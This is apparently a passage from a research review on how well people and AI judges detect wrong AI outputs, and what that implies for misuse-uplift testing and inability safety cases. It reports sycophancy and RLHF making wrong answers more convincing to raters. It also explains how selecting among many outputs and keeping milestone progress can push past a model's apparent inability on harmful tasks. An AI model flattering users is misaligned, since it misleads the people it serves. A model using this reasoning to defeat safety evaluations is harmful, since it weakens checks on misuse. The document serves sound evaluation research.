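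Zhu and colleagues have evidence of a smaller effect in models trained by others. Tulu 3.1 8B went through a stage of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Of the wrong GSM8K answers that AI raters had misjudged from the answer alone, the raters caught 72% before that stage and 60% after it. Accuracy improved over training as a whole. Because the raters were models, this is only indirect evidence about people.

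People can also favour answers that agree with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human evaluators more often preferred answers matching the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) models best-of-n as applying the same kind of pressure when the model is in use.

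Bo and Kazemitabaar (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, built two chatbots for novices working on a complex problem, one that endorsed users' misconceptions and one that corrected them. With the chatbot that endorsed them, 47.4% of interactions involving misconceptions ended in unhelpful reliance, compared with 3% with the other. Users rated the two equally helpful, and 71% noticed no difference in flattery. When people like this check answers, their false positive rate (FPR) is highest on wrong answers they already believe.

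### Experts, novices and shared mistakes

Studies that compare people of different skill mostly find a difference in bias, meaning how readily people accept an answer, rather than the higher d′ expected of experts. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with novices making tutoring decisions with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The novices followed the AI more, so they were more accurate overall but made more wrong decisions when the AI was wrong. The tutors sometimes rejected good advice. In most conditions, people with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone. When the AI gave written reasoning, people accepted more of its advice, both right and wrong.

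Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied signal detection theory to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether an offender would be arrested again, and the AI was usually a specialized classifier. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgment, the person switched to its answer 34% of the time when the AI was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those rates give a likelihood ratio of 1.7 and a d′ of only 0.4, and they show a bias towards rejecting advice.

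In the five datasets that tested the same people with and without AI, participants were sorted into high, middle and low performers. The high performers were also more accurate with AI advice, but they showed no systematic advantage in d′ or difference in bias. They seem to have done better mainly because their own first answers were more often right.

Berger and colleagues propose having a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settle disagreements. This person sided with the AI in 71% of cases where it was right and 53% where it was wrong, a d′ of 0.5. Accuracy rose by about 4.5 points, almost entirely because the second person sided with the AI more often and the AI was right in 77% of cases overall. The same leniency would lower accuracy if the generator were weak.

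The AI was wrong in 23% of cases. This includes about 13% where the person had disagreed with it and 10% where the person had independently made the same mistake, since each decision had only two options. Greater caution towards AI advice would therefore not catch roughly four in ten of the AI's errors, because the person already believed the wrong answer.

Experts can do better when they have already studied the material. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos and then saw an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had altered 34 of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, but later dropped eight of these because the experts had no clear consensus or could not have detected the error from the video alone. The experts rated how much they agreed with each score, and these ratings separated unaltered scores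 from the remaining 26 altered ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.77.

Under the bell-curve assumption, the experts' area under the ROC curve corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0. An expert lenient enough to accept 90% of the good scores would then also accept about 59% of the altered ones, for a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The AI's comments still helped the experts score closer to the reference, reducing their average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points. However, the researcher who set that reference had also read the AI's comments, so the improvement may be overstated.

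Experts also leave some things unchecked. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) observed ten researchers as they judged AI answers about scientific papers. All ten compared the answers with the papers, but only one checked the citations without first coming across a wrong one.

### When checking is easier than producing

A weak model helps most when a person can recognize a right answer but can't produce it. Irons and colleagues' readers were in this position when the answer was a single fact, such as where a study took place, because finding one sentence in the article settles the question. The three groups were about equally accurate on these answers. Lists and summaries require a reader to check much more of the article. Accuracy fell on these, and the group with AI explanations did significantly worse than the group with the full article.

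The AI's answers were hardest to check on the visual puzzles. People solved 24.6% of the harder set without help and 53.5% to 60.5% with the AI's answer, depending on the format. The AI alone scored 60%. To confirm that a panel is right, a person has to work out the rule behind the pattern, which is most of the work of solving the puzzle. So people gained mostly by copying the AI and couldn't reliably improve on it.

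Sometimes people have nothing to check an AI's answer against. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake and were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Trusting the AI more would have made people much more accurate, but we know that only because someone had already measured the AI's accuracy.

The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues accepted 30% of wrong programs even before RLHF, although running a program is easier than writing one. In a pilot, they had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, compared with about 34 in the benchmark's own suites. Simple tests were an easy but weak check, and stronger testing would have taken more of their ten minutes.

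### One answer at a time

In nearly all of these experiments, a person sees one AI answer and judges whether it is right. Someone doing best-of-n would read ten or fifty answers and keep the most convincing. Comparing answers might raise d′, because contradictions between them expose errors, as they did for Zhu and colleagues' AI raters. Reading more answers might also lower success, because it raises the chance of meeting an unusually persuasive wrong one. These experiments don't show which effect is larger. They also don't measure how often people succeed at tasks with AI access, which separate trials do.

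At large n the outcome depends on the answers a person is most sure of, and the studies contain too few wrong answers to measure the FPR at that level of confidence. The experiments with counts given above have between four and 26 usable wrong answers per person. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of how well people spot AI teammates, uses a standard correction for small counts, which adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total. With this correction, a person who accepts 9 of 10 right answers and none of 5 wrong ones gets an FPR of 0.5/6, or 8%, and a likelihood ratio of 10. Even a perfect record on those 15 answers gives a ratio of only 11. A test of this size is far too small to detect the ratio of 171 needed to take a 5% generator to 90% success. To be reasonably sure that someone's FPR is below 1%, an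 experimenter would have to show them about 300 wrong answers and see them accept none.

Rating scales measure high confidence only roughly. Wen and colleagues asked readers to rate their confidence in steps of 25%, and after the model was trained with RLHF, readers marked more of its wrong answers about stories as right with 100% confidence. If a person keeps only answers marked right with 100% confidence, the share of those answers that are correct limits how accurate the selection can be. This evidence suggests that RLHF lowered that share.

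The wrong answers in these studies are often artificial. Irons and colleagues used a model's deliberate falsehoods, Dong and colleagues altered scores, and *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) tested 24 people on GPT-5 outputs in which the team had changed the conclusion but left the reasoning intact. A reader can catch the last kind of error by noticing that the conclusion doesn't follow. A model's own errors usually come with reasoning that leads to them, so detection rates for planted errors may overstate how often people catch real ones.

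## What a chooser's discrimination implies for misuse uplift

Before releasing a model, AI developers test whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for instance through a cyberattack. If the model fails at the test tasks, the developer may argue that releasing it is safe. This argument is weaker when the model fails most of the time but not always, because a user who can recognise a good output may sample many and keep a good one. How much weaker depends on that user's TPR and FPR, as with any other checker.

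### Arguments from inability

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments that a safety case can contain into four types. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. The other three types rely on restrictions around the system, its good behaviour, or the word of a credible AI adviser.

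Testing directly whether a model can help with a catastrophic attack would itself be dangerous, so developers use proxy tasks. These are safe tasks chosen so that a model that fails them could not do the dangerous thing either. The argument then needs these premises:

1. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, has found the strategies that could cause the harm and designed proxy tasks to match.
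2. The model fails the proxy tasks even after training on demonstrations of them, and this training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
3. The model will not gain the ability while it is in use.
4. The red team is about as good as real users at finding strategies.

A user who samples and selects makes the fourth premise harder to defend. Clymer and colleagues discuss that premise mainly for scaffolding, the software that developers wrap around a model, and accept that a red team will probably not find the best scaffolding for a given task. A person who discards bad outputs and tries again does some of what scaffolding does. Clymer and colleagues propose a margin of safety, where the developer shows that the model also fails much easier versions of the task.

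*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument for cyberattacks. Its central claim is that the model "cannot uplift" a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. To support this claim, an evaluator has to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search. The evaluator can then test the model working alone, working with hints, or helping people who do the task themselves. Experiments with people are expensive, and paid volunteers may not be as determined as real attackers. Goemans and colleagues accept that the lack of reliable data from such experiments makes an inability case less credible.

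Later work relies less on inability arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects early safety cases to rely on them and later ones to focus on something else. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts them for models that fail the proxy tasks but calls for explicit mitigations once a model has the dangerous capability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) bases its argument on the safeguards themselves. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) says that a realistic test of manipulation needs human participants from the start.

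### Two choosers

Suppose a model gets a task right in 1% of attempts (p = 0.01), and two people each accept 90% of its right outputs. One of them also accepts 30% of its wrong outputs, and the other only 1%. The ceiling formula caps the weak chooser at 3% and the skilled one at 48%:

| Outputs available | Weak chooser (FPR 30%) | Skilled chooser (FPR 1%) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1% |
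| 10 | 2.9% | 8.3% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 2.9% | 41% | 63% |
| Unlimited | 2.9% | 48% | 100% |

The weak chooser settles on an output after looking at about three, and the skilled chooser after about 53. If each output takes ten minutes to judge, the skilled chooser spends nearly nine hours to get a 48% chance of success.

A 3% ceiling is still three times the model's own success rate, and it applies to one person making one choice. If a thousand people tried independently, about 29 would choose a correct output.

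The calculation also assumes that people judge only finished outputs. Suppose the task has five steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time, and so completes all five in about 1% of attempts. If the weak chooser can judge each step before going on, with the same error rates as for finished outputs, the ceiling is 67% per step and 13% for the whole task. For the skilled chooser it is 98% per step and 92% overall. Two tasks with the same 1% success rate can therefore have very different ceilings, depending on whether a person can judge the steps separately.

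### Gains over working without the model

A high ceiling is not the same as high uplift, which is how much better a person does with the model than without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools such as search engines already allow. They measure it as a ratio, success with the model divided by success without it. The difference between the two is just as informative. Here are both measures for three people, with invented success rates for working without the model:

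| Person | Without the model | Ceiling with it | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, FPR 30% | 0.1% | 2.9% | 2.8 points | 29 |
| Expert, FPR 1% | 40% | 47.6% | 7.6 points | 1.2 |
| Novice with a reliable test, FPR 1% | 0.1% | 47.6% | 47.5 points | 476 |

The expert has a high ceiling but little uplift, because the knowledge that helps someone recognise a right output usually helps them produce one too. The novice with a reliable test gains the most, but this requires a task that is much easier to check than to do. The first novice's gain is far larger than the expert's when measured as a ratio but smaller when measured as a difference, so an evaluator should report both. The ratio is infinite when the person's success rate without the model is zero, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given someone a new capability.

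Uplift can be zero or negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as its main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence may not show.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The combined test is necessary because people with a model sometimes beat both. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people answered 57% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, and the model alone got 66%. People who could talk to the model got 75%, so the model's own score was not an upper limit on what its users could do.

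### Whether a weak chooser limits the risk

If people rely only on their own judgment and their error rates stay fixed, the 3% ceiling supports the claim that a model is safe in the hands of those who can't tell its good outputs from its bad ones. In practice, people can test an output, ask another model, or get better at judging.

Trying an output is itself a check, and its false positive rate is close to zero if success is plain to see. The person's own discrimination then determines how many trials they need, rather than capping their success. Someone who tries every output needs 100 trials per success on average. Trying only the outputs that look right lowers the average to 34 for the weak chooser and about two for the skilled chooser. With time and money for ten trials, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% without this screening, 26% for the weak chooser and 99.8% for the skilled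 chooser.

When trials take little time and money, a weak chooser is hardly a limit. Many computer tasks are like this. Goemans and colleagues' proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, security puzzles in which the solver either finds a hidden string or doesn't. Coverage is the relevant figure for such tasks.

Discrimination matters again when each trial takes weeks or uses up scarce materials. If 3% of accepted outputs are right, then by the cost rule for wrong answers, acting on one makes sense only if a success is worth more than 33 times the loss from a failure. Some failures also give no usable signal, because the person can't tell which step went wrong. Even reading the outputs takes time. One user in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) gave up on using chatbots to find research papers because sifting through the invented ones took at least as long as finding real ones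 unaided.

If the weak chooser adds another model as a second checker, with the same error rates and independent mistakes, the ceiling rises from 3% to 8%. It reaches 21% with three checkers and 45% with four, which is nearly the skilled chooser's ceiling. But if all four make the same mistakes, the ceiling stays at 3%. AI judges share many errors, as they did on MATH500.

AI judges also do worse at choosing from several outputs than simple tests suggest. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), they were less accurate at finding the verified output among four to seven flawed alternatives than at scoring one good output against one flawed one. The objection is also limited because a public model that can check a task reliably can often do it too, in which case the weaker model adds little to what people could already achieve. The objection is strongest for tasks that are easier to check than to do, for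 models as well as people.

People can also learn to choose better. If practice cuts the weak chooser's FPR from 30% to 10%, the ceiling rises from 3% to 8%. But they can't learn this without finding out which accepted outputs were wrong. Two trials from 2026 give some idea of the net effect.

### Novices on computer-based biology tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no biology training on eight sets of questions and coding tasks. Participants worked under one of two conditions, either with several AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Ten alternated between the conditions from task to task. The other 47 knew how to program, and each typically did one task in one condition. The longest task allowed 13 hours.

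After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, a difference of about 12 percentage points. The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets. Experts using the internet but no AI had also attempted four of the sets, and novices with AI beat them on three.

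The models alone often did even better than novices with AI. On two of the sets, the best model scored 49% and 61%, while novices with AI scored 25% and 42%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But that set had only 18 questions, so 27.8% is equivalent to five correct answers. A few participants had also found questions from it posted online.

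People would have scored higher on most sets if they had copied the best model's answers, and one explanation is that they chose badly. People with AI were also overconfident, with an average score of about 45% when they said they were 100% confident. A person who kept only the answers they felt certain of would still be wrong about half the time.

Several other explanations fit the results as well:

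- Many people may have trusted the models too little, by overruling right answers or not asking for a direct answer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.
- Participants used a mixture of models, and only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which came out halfway through the study. Comparing them with the best single model gives that model an advantage, because nobody knew in advance which one would be best for each set.
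- Most people on the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers, so they had little reason to push for the best result.
- Models sometimes refused to answer. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because the AI annotators who coded the participants' notes recorded refusals in 25% of cases with AI and in 22% of cases without it. Since the control group had no models to refuse them, the coding must be rough. The same caution applies to the finding that 83% of participants with AI tried to verify its outputs.
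- On one set, the instructions for human participants left out a section that counted for three of the ten grading points for the models. People with AI did no better than the control group on this set (53% against 58%), perhaps because everyone received a key paper at the start.

An evaluator could use chat logs to count how often the right answer appeared in a person's conversations and how often the person then submitted it. The person had trouble getting the answer out of the model if it rarely appeared, and trouble selecting it if it appeared often but they submitted something else.

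### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The effect was much smaller in hands-on work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five laboratory tasks without human guidance, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

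The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three of the tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the measured uplift was slightly negative and well within chance. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, the estimated success rate was 1.4 times as high with AI as without it (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

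The trial had little power to detect a moderate effect. Its planners had assumed that 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group would finish. At the control group's actual rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Vaccaro and colleagues warn against treating a non-significant result as evidence of safety. They recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the effect falls inside a range chosen beforehand, and give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. The pooled interval lies entirely below five, so the trial is evidence against an average gain that large, but its results are compatible with a doubling.

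Hong and colleagues' result is also weak evidence about the worst case. They warn against using it that way because the models date from mid-2025, the participants had only four hours of training in using them, and better tools may help more. Today's models are much stronger than the ones they tested.

The results support the reply that trials take time. Participants had unlimited attempts and objective tests of their work, but more than nine in ten did not succeed within eight weeks. They also showed no clear signs of learning to use the models better. On the one task with enough successes to analyze, people who used the models more did no better. Between week 2 and week 8, the AI group's belief that the models were helping fell, while the control group's belief that models would have helped rose.

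Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise wrong or incomplete answers, which would make them weak choosers, and may also struggle to get good answers. The trial's results can't separate these two possibilities. A third possibility is that people had the right instructions but couldn't carry them out. The ceiling formula counts a task as done once the person has picked the right answer, so it overstates success at manual work.

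### What evaluators can measure

An inability argument that allows for a user who selects among outputs needs more than the model's single-attempt success rate, starting with coverage, measured up to the number of outputs a determined user could realistically go through. Coverage is an upper bound on success for a user who only selects, whatever their discrimination. A user who edits outputs, combines them or feeds errors back to the model can exceed that bound.

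Success measured with a realistic checker comes closer to what a user would achieve. The checker can be a person from the group of concern, or an AI judge whose threshold gives about the same error rates as those people. In an older method, which Phuong and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model writes several versions of each step, sorted by the probability the model assigns them, and an expert takes the first one that makes progress. Because the aim was to estimate how often the model would succeed alone, taking the version in position i lowers the estimate by a factor of i(i + 1).

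Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, found that expert best-of-n estimates of a model's success rate were consistently too low and barely related to the true rates. The estimate multiplies a factor for each step, and that factor is at most one half, even when the expert takes the first version. On a five-step task where the first version is always good, the estimate is therefore 1/32, or 3%, even though the model needed no help. The experiment is still useful for misuse evaluations if the evaluator ignores that estimate and records how often the expert and model finish the task together, which directly measures what a skilled chooser can do.

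Evaluators can also measure the chooser's error rates by having people judge right and wrong outputs on safe proxy tasks, with many more wrong outputs per person than the detection studies used. The outputs should come from the model under test, because error rates measured on another model may not carry over.

With these rates and the model's success rate, an evaluator can predict the best people could do by selection alone and compare it with how they actually do. If people do much worse, they are probably failing to get good outputs or to carry them out. If they do better, they are doing more than selecting among outputs.

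Measuring uplift also requires a control group, and it is getting harder to keep control participants from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, points out that search engines now include AI, that control participants can use public models after hours, and that incentives can change the results dramatically. It recommends that reports make clear what an experiment has the power to show. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 control participants reported some use of AI, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

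A developer who argues that a model is safe because it can't cause serious harm is making a go/no-go claim, which needs an upper bound on uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) questions whether uplift studies should test for a single effect. It argues instead for a rich description of how AI changes people's behaviour, on the grounds that regulators don't currently need a go/no-go answer. Such a description can explain why uplift occurs.

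### What a few failures show

Evaluators often run a hard task only a few times. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with quite different success rates, and the ceilings at those rates are far apart:

| True success rate | Chance of ten failures in ten | Ceiling, FPR 30% | Ceiling, FPR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.3% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 90% | 2.9% | 48% |
| 10% | 35% | 25% | 91% |

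As with a person's false positive rate, it takes about 300 straight failures to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%. As with top-score selection, the results of a small run with a real checker do not predict those of a large one.

Splitting a task into milestones, and testing each from a prepared starting point, gives more information from the same number of runs. But the result then depends on how much progress a user loses after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalyzed a published test in which a model failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. They asked how many attempts a user could make before the chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer was at least 169 if every failure sends the user back to the start, but only ten if the user keeps all earlier progress.

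A chooser who can tell a good partial result from a bad one can keep progress after a failure instead of starting over. Let q be the success rate at each of four milestones and B the number of attempts. Starting over after every failure requires four successes in a row, which for small q has a probability of about B × q⁴. Keeping progress requires only four successes at any time, with a probability of about (Bq)⁴/24, which grows with the fourth power of B.

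Both figures assume that the chance of success in real use never exceeds the chance in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the test doesn't check it. A user who learns from failures, finds a better checker or finds another route to the goal would violate it. Højmark and colleagues saw the effect of other routes when they compared milestone estimates with full runs on ten agent tasks. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were consistently too low, and the true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on seven tasks.

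A plateau in one model's performance is also weak evidence about later models. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) examined how benchmark scores rise as models use more tokens (the word pieces they read and write) to answer. For models from every half-year studied, gains shrank and then stopped as token use grew, and models trained with more computing power scored higher at any token budget. On GPQA, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match the scores larger ones reached with 111,300. This makes it less likely that a weak model can catch up by running longer. But on most benchmarks, newer models kept improving up to larger token budgets than older ones had, so a model's successor may not plateau at the same point.
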